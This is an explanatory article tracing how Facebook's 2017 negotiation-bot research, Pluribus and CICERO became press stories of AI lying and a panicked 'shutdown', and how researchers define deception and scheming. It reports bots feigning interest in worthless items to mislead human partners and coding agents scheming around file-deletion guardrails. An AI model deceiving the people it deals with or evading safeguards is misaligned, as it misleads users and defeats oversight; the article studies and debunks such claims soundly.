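# Early AI deception scares in the press: Facebook's negotiating bots, CICERO and the scheming stories that followed

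## Deception, scheming and the path from paper to headline

Most readers learn from the press about claims that an artificial intelligence (AI) program has lied to people or escaped their control. Two often-repeated early examples concern programs from Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021.

In July 2017, news media in many countries reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they began talking to each other in a language of their own. The Independent made the claim in its headline, *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017). The fact-checking site Snopes examined a version in which worried researchers hurriedly abandoned the program once they realised what the bots were inventing. *If software is narrative*, a history of the much older chatbot ELIZA, opens with the episode, which it calls "a worrying story" that circulated around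 the world.

The other example is CICERO, a program Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Meta presented it in 2022 as largely honest. A year later, researchers who had reviewed its game records wrote in The Conversation that it was "a master of deception", and by 2024 many writers were citing it as an AI that had learned to lie.

Since then, researchers have reported that newer and far more general systems "scheme" against the people who run them. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, the media have picked up this work "often in lurid terms". The Facebook and CICERO stories are old enough to trace from the laboratory through the coverage to the corrections. They raise the question of how much of the public version of the newer reports comes from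 what the systems did, and how much people added along the way.

### Two senses of deception

A poker player who bluffs makes a large bet on weak cards to mislead the others into folding. In 2019 Pluribus, a program Facebook built with Carnegie Mellon University, made the same kind of bet against professional players. Noam Brown, the lead researcher, explained in BBC News' *Pluribus* that the program does not treat a bluff as dishonest, only as "the way to make the most money". *AI Deception*, by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), lists the same bluffs among its examples of AI systems that deceive. Brown and Park agree on what the program did but mean different things by deception.

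Park and colleagues define deception by behaviour. A system deceives if it regularly produces false beliefs in others because doing so serves some outcome other than truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions. "Regularly" excludes accidents, and the outcome has to explain why the system keeps producing false beliefs, as winning explains why a player bluffs. They argue that, for judging risk, it is enough to ask whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human.

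In the older sense, to deceive is to say or do something with the intention of making someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains why many philosophers insist on the intention. Without that requirement, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive everyone who saw it. A woman would also deceive her friend if she announced a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he thought of C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers hold that she misled him without deceiving him, though others accept that a person can deceive by accident.

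Pluribus's bluff counts as deception in the behavioural sense, because opponents form false beliefs about its cards and its bets earn money as a result. To count in the intentional sense, the program would have to believe its cards are weak and bet in order to make others think otherwise. The way it chooses its bets gives little sign of this. According to Facebook (2019), it works out what it would do with every hand it might hold, balances its bets across all of them to stay unpredictable, and then plays the action for the hand it has. Its goal is to win chips, and nobody gave it the separate goal of creating false beliefs. The method does take account of how its bets look to opponents, though, which could be taken as some evidence of intent.

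Park and colleagues have some sympathy with that search. In an appendix, they describe functionalism, the view that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief in a system's behaviour, and argue that some AI systems may well have beliefs and goals on that view. They also consider critics who think these systems only play roles, or only predict words without understanding them. They reply that the output still leads people to true or false beliefs, and an observer can check which. The best argument for the behavioural sense is that researchers can apply it without first settling what goes on inside the machine.

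Defining deception by whether the listener ends up with a false belief includes conduct few people would call deceitful. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, study deception in Diplomacy partly by counting broken commitments, where a player states a move and then does not make it. A computer can find these by comparing messages with moves, but the player may have changed plans and told nobody. Wongkamjan and colleagues still count that as deception because it leaves the listener with a false belief, though they note that a broken commitment can be an honest mistake rather than a lie.

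Bargaining complicates matters further because the parties often expect untruths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two hardened negotiators who each know that the other routinely misstates his limits. One says, "That is the highest I can go." On the philosopher Thomas Carson's account, this is not a lie, because nobody in that setting vouches for the truth of such a statement. If the other negotiator does not believe it, it is not deception in any sense either, because it produces no false belief. Facebook's bots bargained, and CICERO played a game in which people expect betrayal, so whether they deceived anyone depends partly on what their listeners were prepared to believe.

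Later technical definitions tend to focus on behaviour, though they do not fully agree. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey with the same short title as Park's, does not require intention but does require that the false belief benefit the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) starts from a stricter definition by Ward and colleagues, in which the deceiver acts intentionally and does not believe the claim. It then defines accepting a claim as acting as though the claim were true, which makes the definition largely behavioural. A reader who sees "deceive" in an abstract therefore cannot tell from the word alone what the researchers measured.

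### How such systems learn

Pluribus learned to bluff without being taught to. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. In self-play, it does this against copies or earlier versions of itself. Pluribus used a variant of these methods suited to card games, starting with random play and using no records of human games. After each simulated hand, the training procedure reviewed one player's decisions, estimated how much better or worse each alternative would have done, and made the better choices more probable. This process leads to occasional bluffing because opponents learn to fold to big bets from a player who never bluffs, and a player who always bluffs is predictable enough to lose money.

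This kind of training rewards results. It does not discourage misleading messages or garbled sentences that score as well as honest or grammatical ones, unless the designers build a preference for honesty or grammar into the score. Summerfield and colleagues point to a large literature on programs that optimized a badly specified score in ways their designers did not want.

A language model is trained to predict the next word in large quantities of human writing, and it writes by making that prediction again and again. Its output therefore sounds like a person talking and repeats people's mistakes. Park and colleagues cite model outputs warning that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis. They count even this imitation as deception, which shows how broad the behavioural sense of the word can be. Facebook's negotiating bots and CICERO both combined learned language with the pursuit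 of a score. A single quoted message is weak evidence about either of them, since the same words could come from imitation or from whatever helped the program to win.

### What scheming adds

Scheming is a narrower charge than deception. It means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, while appearing to comply. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) requires both that the system's goal differ from what its developers or deployers want and that the system conceal its aims, actions or abilities from human oversight. A poker bluff meets neither condition. Facebook built Pluribus to win at poker, the program misled only its opponents, and its developers discussed the bluffing in public.

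Researchers differ on what counts as scheming. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves), requires both a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power and deliberate hiding. The hiding can include passing off a grab for resources as an efficiency measure. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the term more broadly. They describe coding agents that schemed to get around guardrails against deleting files so that they could finish a task. This behaviour did not involve self-protection or power, so the agents would probably not qualify under the *SchemeArena* definition.

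Shaffer Shane and colleagues also use a separate label, "scheming-related", for behaviour that shows only misalignment or only concealment, or that may be a precursor to scheming. They identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in transcripts that users posted on the social network X. Because the label covers behaviour that falls short of scheming, a headline announcing 698 cases of AI scheming would be wrong.

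Summerfield and colleagues go further and break the statement that AI systems scheme into as many as four claims:

- The system has goals that diverge from what people want.
- It tends to pursue those goals without instruction, or even against instructions.
- It knows that the goals diverge, and uses subterfuge to hide them.
- It knows that it is an AI system which people can prompt and train, and may take steps to influence that process.

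Summerfield and colleagues also separate capability from propensity. Concealing something when a researcher tells it to doesn't show that a model would do so without the instruction. Claims about what the system knows rely on the intentional sense of deception, or something close to it. Showing that a program regularly leaves people with false beliefs is therefore not enough to show that it schemes. The researchers ask for control conditions, less reliance on anecdote and less unwarranted language about minds because they take the risk seriously.

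### From the experiment to what people remember

A finding about an AI system typically passes through seven stages: the experiment, the paper, the company announcement, the first news report, the chain of later citations, the correction, and what people remember. At most stages, someone rewrites the claim for new readers. Some findings skip a stage, and a correction may appear while other outlets are still copying the original story.

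The path from paper to headline begins with the researchers' own vocabulary. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, notes that "learn", "read" and "predict" have long had technical meanings in computing; "learn" goes back to a 1959 paper on programs that play checkers. A newcomer may take any of these words to mean that the machine thinks. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, used a language model to measure, from the surrounding words, how far a text frames a thing as a person. With an adapted version, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) found humanlike framing in over 40% of abstracts on large language models in January 2023 and in 48% by December 2024. An abstract counted if it had even one such sentence, so these figures measure how common the framing is but give little indication of how strong it is. Bold claims about what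 a system can do also start in papers. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) cites a 2017 paper that called its Go-playing program "superhuman" and said it worked without human knowledge.

Health research has good measurements of exaggeration at the announcement stage. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, compared journal articles with British university press releases and the news stories that followed. Where a study had found only a correlation, 27% of the releases made a stronger causal claim than the article did. News stories overstated causation 82% of the time when the release had done so, compared with 16% when it had not. This is evidence against blaming journalists first, although it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news,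 and the results may not apply to AI companies. Overstating causation did not seem to win releases more coverage, since 57% of those that did so were covered, compared with 56% of the others.

Cheng and colleagues found more humanlike framing in news headlines than in the research papers the stories cited. Other outlets then take up the story, forming a citation chain when each relies on an earlier report instead of the original research. A reader who sees the same claim in four newspapers may think it has been confirmed four times. In August 2017, The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* traced alarmed headlines in the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph to a single Facebook blog post.

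A correction, whether a note under an article, a fact-check or a fresh analysis of the data, reaches people who already know the story. Psychologists call the result the continued influence effect, which *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes as the persistence of retracted information in memory, reasoning and decisions. In the standard experiment, volunteers read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and a later message withdraws that explanation. When asked afterwards what might have caused the explosions during the fire, many still mention the liquids, although they remember the details of the event well enough. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that a correction usually reduces people's reliance on the false information, but often not to the level of people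 who never read it.

Four questions help to find where a story changed on this path:

1. **What did the system do?** The answer has to come from the experiment's own records and describe behaviour, before anyone chooses between "bluffed", "lied" and "schemed".
2. **Who first overstated it, and in which direction?** It may have been the researchers, the company or the press, and the error can run towards reassurance as easily as towards alarm.
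3. **What did the correction say?** A critic may dispute the facts, the wording or the motive that others read into them, and may overshoot in turn.
4. **What survived?** Later articles and papers that mention the case only in passing are good evidence here, since they show which version their authors had in mind.

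## What Facebook's negotiation bots did

The bots in the 2017 headlines came from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an attempt to train a program to negotiate with people in ordinary English. All five researchers worked at Facebook's AI research lab, and two were also at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They chose negotiation because it requires both language and planning, and because a negotiator's success is easy to score.

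### The game and the training

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and must agree on who gets what. Each has a private list of what the items are worth to them. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each player, but the item values differ, so a hat may be worth 5 points to one player and 2 to the other. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. After ten turns they may give up, and then both get nothing. When one player signals a deal, each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both get nothing.

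The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play this game in pairs. Workers earned 15 cents a conversation, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations. The pairs reached a deal 80.1% of the time, and the average score was 6.0 points.

The researchers first trained the bot by imitation. They turned each conversation into two examples, one from each player's side, and trained a neural network to predict every next word given that player's item values. Another part of the network learned to predict the final division. The bot wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. A slide from the team's talk about the work, *Deal of No Deal?* [sic] by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, shows a player demanding everything and the bot replying, "Sounds good to me!"

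The second stage was reinforcement learning. Two copies of the imitation bot bargained with each other in 4,086 simulated conversations, and only one of them learned from the results. Training made the words it had used more probable if it scored above its running average and less probable if it scored below. Later words had more weight. In a conversation of *T* words, the word at position *t* had a weight of 0.95^(*T*−*t*) × (*r* − *μ*), where *r* is the bot's score and *μ* is the running average. A word 20 places before the end had about 36% of the weight of the last one.

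The third technique, dialogue rollouts, runs during the conversation and requires no further training. Before each turn, the bot drafts 10 candidate messages. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation 5 times, writing both sides' messages, and calculates how many points it would score from each ending. It multiplies those points by the estimated probability of that division, because the players score nothing if their entries don't match. It then sends the candidate with the highest average.

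In an example from the slides, the other player offers the bot one book and wants the rest. Accepting earns the bot 2 points in every simulation. Refusing and demanding all three hats earns it 9 points in one simulation, where the other player agrees, and 6 in another, where the other player offers two hats. The average is 7.5, so the bot refuses.

### Results against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of their bot against Mechanical Turk workers, using collections and values that had not appeared in training. They told the workers that their partners were human, and few seem to have realised they were negotiating with bots.

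| Version | Average points, bot to person | Average points when they agreed | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% |

The last version was the only one to outscore its human partners, by 4.6 points to 4.2, and it is the one people usually mean by Facebook's best negotiator. It did well when it got a deal, but it got one in only 57.2% of conversations. The version that used rollouts without reinforcement learning earned more points, 5.2 on average. The last version and its partner averaged 8.8 points between them, while two people bargaining with each other in the original data averaged 12 (6.0 each). This comparison is rough because the test used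 different collections of items.

The problem came from practicing against the imitation bot. The same version reached a deal with that bot 94.4% of the time and won by 8.3 points to 4.2, largely because the imitation bot gives way when the other side repeats a demand. People often preferred to walk away with nothing instead. In one conversation from the slides, a person asks for two balls and the book, then asks, "Are you reading what I am saying?" The bot sends "I will take the balls and hat" four times, and they reach no deal.

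### Had the bots learned to deceive?

In their introduction, Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". They reported "numerous cases" in which a bot feigned interest in an item worth nothing to it and later gave the item up as if compromising. Their printed example comes from the version with both reinforcement learning and rollouts, and uses these values:

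| Item | Number | Value of each to the bot | Value of each to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The bot opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused, writing that "the ball is not going to give me anything". The bot replied that it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person agreed. The bot scored 10 points with both hats, and the person scored 6 with four books and the ball.

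The bot made no false statement about its values. It asked for books that were worth nothing to it, but it never wrote that it liked or needed them. Only the person made a remark that conflicts with their point values, since the ball was worth 2 points to them, though they may have meant only that it was not enough.

There is still a good argument for calling this deception. The players cannot see each other's values and have to guess them from what the other asks for. Facebook's example in its announcement was that if you say you want the ball, you must value it highly. A person who reasons this way will take a demand for "everything else" as a sign that the bot values the books. Giving up the books then looks like a sacrifice and invites one in return. The person here conceded both hats, each worth 2 points to them. That would be deception in the behavioural sense, since a request can create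 a false belief just as a statement can.

Lewis and colleagues also had a reason to expect deception. Most people in the training data were honest, so the network would assign a low probability to a deceptive message. But rollouts select messages by expected score, which may be high for a deceptive message.

The other reading is that the bot made a high opening bid, as people do when they haggle. The scoring supports this, because the books were worth nothing to the bot and the first proposal would have given it 10 points, the same as it got from the second. A bot that simply tends to ask for a lot would have produced the same conversation. But one can also argue that, since the books brought no points, their only use was as something to give away, so the example fits both readings.

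The paper sets a demanding standard for deceit, which it says "requires hypothesising the other agent's beliefs", a skill that children learn relatively late. In rollouts, the program predicts what the partner will write next and what division will follow, with no separate step for estimating what the partner believes. The experiment does not test for more than prediction, although predicting how people respond to a feint is arguably a crude form of modelling their beliefs. Alex Rudnicky, who studies communication between humans and robots at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios, for *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate*, that the result was interesting because a bot could work through complex human behaviour "without having to truly understand" it.

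Another of the bot's habits supports the score-based explanation. It often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that, in the human conversations, messages with this opening usually came at the end and rarely led to more bargaining. The simulations would therefore predict that an offer beginning with "Deal" was likely to succeed. Taken literally, announcing a deal that does not exist is more misleading than asking for unwanted books. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless classed the false announcement as a common linguistic error and the request for books as deceit, although the same search for a high expected score can explain both.

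The origin of the feint is also uncertain. The bot uses rollouts to choose among messages drafted by a network that learned from people, and 76% of the messages the imitation bot wrote when talking to itself appeared word for word in the training data, so people may have used the tactic first. According to a Quartz report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Built an AI System That Learned To Lie*, Facebook was not sure whether the bot had learned it from the human hagglers or found it by accident.

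The bot sometimes revealed its real preferences instead of feigning interest. In another printed conversation, a book was worth 6 points to the same version of the bot, a hat was worth 4 and three balls were worth nothing. It opened by offering the person the balls in return for the book and the hat.

Under Park and colleagues' behavioural definition, a system deceives if it regularly produces false beliefs in others because those beliefs benefit it. Lewis and colleagues gave no count of the feints, did not measure whether they raised the bot's score, and did not ask the human partners what they had come to believe. They could have checked whether the score-trained bots asked for worthless items more often than the imitation bot did, and whether doing so got them better deals. Without that comparison, the examples plausibly show deception in the behavioural sense, but the paper does not establish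 it. The evidence for deception in the intentional sense is weaker still, although one of the team's slides is headed "Models apparently deliberately deceptive".

### Why the bots drifted away from English

The private "language" came from a different part of the work. When the researchers let both bots learn during reinforcement learning, the pair diverged from human language, so the researchers held the second bot fixed. Lewis later told Snopes that in some initial experiments the team had rewarded the bots only for achieving their goal, not for using good English. After thousands of conversations, the bots were using words in ways that people would not.

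The score depends only on the final division of the items. Suppose one bot starts to write "hats hats me" where it used to write "I need both hats". A partner that learned from human conversations and no longer changes will probably misread the new phrase, and misunderstandings lower the score. Training with a fixed partner therefore keeps the first bot's language fairly close to English. A partner that is still learning can adapt to "hats hats me". The new phrase then works as well as the old one, so neither bot would score higher by going back, and further changes can build on the new phrase.

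Researchers call this language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a slow loss of grammar and meaning in bots trained mainly to complete a task. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) gives the same explanation for its worst form, that a speaker and a listener learning at the same time can adapt to habits only they share.

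Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there are many sensible things to say at any point. Lee, Cho and Kiela therefore built a task with known right answers for *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). One program translated a French sentence into English, and a second translated that English into German. They rewarded the first program only for how well its English helped the second produce the right German. They scored both translations with BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, where a higher score is better.

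The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5 while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. Given a sentence about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first program left out the word "man" and repeated "table" over and over, but the second program still produced the German for "man". In one run, the first program wrote "punk" instead of "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the human translation used "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the programs had acquired the new meaning while learning together.

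In that experiment, the system performed better when its English stayed readable. When Lee and colleagues added a reward for plausible English, the English score recovered to between 21.6 and 25.1, depending on the text they used to judge plausibility. The German score, which had already risen while the English drifted, rose further to around 27.

### What "balls have zero to me" may have meant

The best-known example of drift is an exchange between two Facebook bots that reporters called Bob and Alice. It appears in the team's slides, just before the list of remedies, and in an Atlantic article by Adrienne LaFrance that Nextgov republished as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). Bob opens with "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Alice answers "balls have zero to me", with "to me" repeated eight times and a final "to". They continue like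 this for several turns, with Bob adding or dropping an "i" or a "you" and Alice switching between "zero", "0" and "a ball".

Some of the exchange resembles bargaining. Bob's "everything else" is a common phrase in the human conversations, and his message might be a shortened form of "I can have everything else". Alice's might mean that balls are worth nothing to her, or that she is getting none. These are guesses based on the words' English meanings, which can become unreliable, as the "punk" example shows.

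Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, suggested a possible explanation for the repetition in an interview that Snopes quotes. He said that bots invent codewords, and that saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. He gave this as a general illustration and did not claim to have decoded Alice's message. The explanation is hard to apply to her message because she repeats "to me" eight times, and the game never has more than seven items in total.

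A more mundane explanation comes from the translation experiment. Lee and colleagues found that their first program tended to repeat the same word because it had no incentive to produce the marker that ends a sentence, so they had to impose a maximum length. Alice's stray final "to" and Bob's rows of full stops look much like the ends of messages that ran on until something cut them off. If so, the repetition may carry no meaning, even if the words before it do.

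There is some evidence that the drifted messages worked. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still led to deals. Reynolds (2017), in *Chatbots learn how to negotiate and drive a hard bargain*, reported that the bot trained only for its score, which produced nonsense, negotiated slightly better than the readable one. But the paper gives no scores for that bot, and the spokesperson gave no success rate. The bots could also have reached deals without using the words, since both could see the items and could have settled on a fixed habit, such as one of them always taking the balls. To rule this out, researchers would have to swap or scramble the messages and see whether the bots still reached deals. The published exchange omits the item values and the final division, so outsiders cannot check any interpretation of it.

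The linguist Mark Liberman discussed whether the bots' output was a language in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017). He accepted the word in a loose sense, as in "machine language", but thought the output was probably not like a new human language, though he had too little information to tell. It reminded him of what Google Translate produces when given nonsense. He called the bots' communication "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident" and bet that no direct descendant of it would exist in ten years.

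### The fix was already in the paper

Lewis and colleagues used two safeguards against drift. They kept the bot's partner fixed, and after every four reinforcement learning updates they made one ordinary imitation update on the human conversations, which pulled the bot's wording back towards what people write. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on how programs develop ways to communicate, lists this approach, which it calls "scheduled updates with speaker freezing", among several that researchers have tried.

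A later experiment suggests that the fixed partner alone would not have been enough. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) ran Facebook's released code on the same game with a fixed partner, but without the imitation updates or rollouts. When they rewarded the bot for its own points, it learned to choose an offer and repeat one English sentence, such as "i need the ball", instead of holding a conversation. Human partners gave its behaviour 1.7 out of 5 for reasonableness, compared with 3.8 for a bot trained only to imitate, and only 33% of its conversations ended in agreement. A bot rewarded for fair splits scored 3.2 and reached agreement in 79% of conversations, so the outcome depended on the goal as well as the training method.

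With both safeguards in place, Facebook's bot stayed close to human wording. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts human messages, rose only slightly, from 5.47 for the imitation bot to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues noted that the rise might reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English.

In June 2017, the month before the reports of a shutdown, Lewis and colleagues published their method, which included both safeguards. The peer-reviewed version appeared that September. All four versions of the bot that bargained with people wrote recognisable English. The Bob and Alice exchange came from training runs that the team had stopped and replaced by the time anyone outside Facebook read about them.

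## How the press came to report a shutdown in 2017

The negotiation paper reported that the bots had learned to deceive and that two bots trained together had drifted away from English. Reporters covered both findings in June 2017 without much alarm. By the end of July, the press had turned the drift into a story about frightened engineers and an emergency shutdown, and was treating the deception as a curiosity to mention further down the page.

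### June: a new language and a lying salesman

Lewis and colleagues explained in the paper that they kept the second bot fixed because updating both had "led to divergence from human language". Facebook repeated this explanation when it announced the work in a blog post on 14 June, but added "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating". The added phrase suggests a shared code with meanings, whereas divergence can mean no more than bad grammar, and the researchers had not published any test of whether the bots had such a code. Facebook therefore mildly overstated the finding before any newspaper did, though it also explained in the post how the team had prevented the problem.

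Facebook's post described the deception more mildly than the paper did. It called feigning interest in worthless items one of the bot's "intelligent maneuvers" and a tactic that people use regularly, and it did not use the word "deceive".

Adrienne LaFrance soon quoted the added words about language in The Atlantic and called them "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language". Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017), a notice from 16 June, recommended her article to poetry readers, for whom "the potential here could be great". On 20 June, LaFrance published a follow-up that covered the exchange between Bob and Alice and the linguist Mark Liberman's doubts about it.

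The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (19 June 2017) was also relaxed in tone. It qualified the word "language" with "well, kinda", called the output "mostly gibberish" and said the bots were not "singularity-level beings". But it also reported that the bots had deviated from "scripted norms" and had created their language "without human input", two phrases that appeared again in July. The bots had no script, since they had learned from examples, and the words they garbled came from human conversations.

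Wired UK led with the deception instead. CXM ran its article for business readers as *Facebook Teaches Bots How to Negotiate. They Learn to Lie Instead* (2017). Facebook wanted companies to serve customers through bots on its Messenger app, and Wired UK worried that the bots might become "a little too much like real-world sales agents". Axios and Quartz also reported the bluffing that month. Reporters treated the lying as a joke about salesmen or, at worst, a commercial problem.

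TheWrap's *Facebook Project’s Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers* reported that the bots had discovered that lying can work, and that the researchers "had to pause the experiment" when the bots began communicating in a new way. Neither the paper nor Facebook's post mentions a pause. TheWrap called the results "eerie" but focused mainly on how well the bots made deals.

### July: from "stopped it" to "pulled the plug"

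The next important article was by Mark Wilson, published on Fast Company's design site on 14 July under a headline about whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they can't understand. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quoted its introduction two days later: the researchers realised that their bots "were chattering in a new language", and "Then they stopped it." A reader could take "it" to mean the chatter, the language or the whole experiment.

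The article itself was clearer. Wilson interviewed Lewis and his co-author Dhruv Batra, and reported that Facebook had decided to require its bots to use plain English because, as Lewis told him, "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". Snopes later described the article as free of dystopian fear-mongering, a description that fits the body better than the headline.

Wilson added two technical claims that later writers copied. According to the extracts in Snopes, he wrote that the researchers had "made a mistake in programming" and that they called their set-up a "generative adversarial network". The first claim has some basis, because Batra told him that the bots had "no reward to sticking to English language". The second is wrong. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and another learns to tell them from real examples.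 Facebook's bots bargained with each other and were scored on the deal, and neither had to detect fakes.

Meanwhile, two famous technology executives were arguing about AI in public. On 15 July, Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, answered a question about this in a live broadcast on 24 July and called such doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". These dates come from *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017), a timeline that the Indian fact-checking site BOOM published on 3 August.

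The news site Digital Journal changed Wilson's "stopped" to "shut down". Copies of its article circulated with two different openings. In the copy that EEJournal (2017) posted on 28 July, the researchers acted because of "concerns we could lose control of AI". *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017) instead reported that they acted because they discovered that the AI "was no longer using English". The second reason is close to what Lewis said afterwards, but nothing in the paper or in the quotations from Wilson's interviews supports the fear of losing control.

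Digital Journal also presented the exchange as largely decoded. It said the researchers believed the repeated "i" and "to me" showed the bots working out how many items each should take, but Batra had given Wilson only a general example of how such codewords might work.

Other outlets added to the story. On 28 July, IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (2017) said the system was so good at its job "that the plug was pulled". PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow*, which credited Digital Journal, said the AI had "grown fed up" with English and that its gibberish had "spooked the researchers". It also mentioned Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Several paragraphs later, it gave the real reason, that Facebook wanted bots that could talk with people.

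Sneha traced most of the Indian coverage to copy from the news agency IANS, which cited a Tech Times article of 30 July that linked to an Inquisitr article of 29 July. Inquisitr took the Bob and Alice exchange from Fast Company and turned it into a Skynet story. Sneha's chain is useful but incomplete, because claims of a shutdown and a pulled plug were already circulating by 28 July.

Tech Times wrote that Facebook had to pull the plug "because things got out of hand", a phrase that many readers would see. The Santiago Times used the same wording, then reported that the researchers shut the systems down "and then force[d] them to speak to each other only in English". This report included the correct account, that the systems went on negotiating in English, but calling it a shutdown would probably lead most readers to think they had been turned off.

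The IANS version, dated 31 July, reached readers through sites such as Oneindia, as *Facebook shuts AI system after chabots create own language*, and Gadgets 360, as *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*. Gadgets 360 reported that the new language "defied the provided codes", which makes the drift sound like disobedience, although the code rewarded the bots for points and not for using English. The second half of the article closely followed The Next Web's June report, including the "scripted norms" and the absence of human input, but left out "well, kinda", "mostly gibberish" and the remark about the singularity.

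Gadgets 360 also reported that the incident took place "just days after" Musk and Zuckerberg quarrelled. This was impossible, because Facebook had published the results more than five weeks before Zuckerberg's broadcast. The same article dates the discovery to June. Tracy made a similar mistake in *Facebook shuts down AI after it invents its own creepy language*, writing for the Daily Dot that the shutdown came a few days after Zuckerberg's comments and that the bots "went rogue". Wehner (2017) went further in *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI*, an article for the technology site BGR. He referred to "the events of this weekend" and wrote that Facebook had "no choice but to shut down the system".

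A copying error helps show which outlets drew on which. In the researchers' version of the exchange, Bob begins "i can i i everything else". Fast Company printed "I can can I I everything else", with an extra "can". The extra word also appears in Wehner's article, The Santiago Times and HotHardware's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After It Continued To Communicate*, so their text probably came from Fast Company, directly or through another outlet. Tracy cited Tech Times for the shutdown but printed the longer exchange without the error, so he must have used at least one other source.

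Attributions also became unreliable. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook shuts down AI that made up its own stupid-sounding language* (2017) credited Fast Company with the report that Facebook "pulled the plug". The introduction to Wilson's Fast Company article said only "stopped it", and the article described a change of method. TechSpective's *Facebook AI Creates Its Own Language* (2017), which also ran at Forbes, called the episode a "creepy preview" of the future. It repeated the claims that the bots had departed from their script and had done so without human input, both of which The Next Web had introduced six weeks earlier.

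The British papers followed on Tuesday 1 August. Beal and Jehring (2017) reported in The Sun's *Facebook shuts off AI experiment* that researchers "pulled the plug when they realised what was happening", and compared the incident to *The Terminator*. They quoted the robotics professor Kevin Warwick, who warned that similar communication between military bots "could be lethal". Warwick also called the bots' exchange the first recorded communication of its kind, though the article mentions similar results at other companies. Beal and Jehring included Facebook's explanation that the bots' behaviour was "not what they set out to investigate", but placed it after the warnings.

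*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the Telegraph's headline, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Drum attributed the whole wave of British coverage to Facebook's June blog post. The post was the source of the claim about the bots' language, but the shutdown and the names Bob and Alice were added later in the chain of reporting.

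### Why the language claim became the scare

The quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg is the best explanation for the timing. Snopes thought it was probably not a coincidence, and the stories support this. Gadgets 360, Wehner, The Santiago Times and The Sun all mentioned Musk, and Tracy mentioned Zuckerberg's criticism of the doomsayers. The quarrel made an obscure experiment at Zuckerberg's company look like evidence in a public argument. TechRadar (2017) noted that what it called the "panic-stoking" tabloids had only just noticed a post from June. But the quarrel does not explain why the press reported a shutdown, since a Facebook bot that had taught itself to lie would have embarrassed Zuckerberg at least as much.

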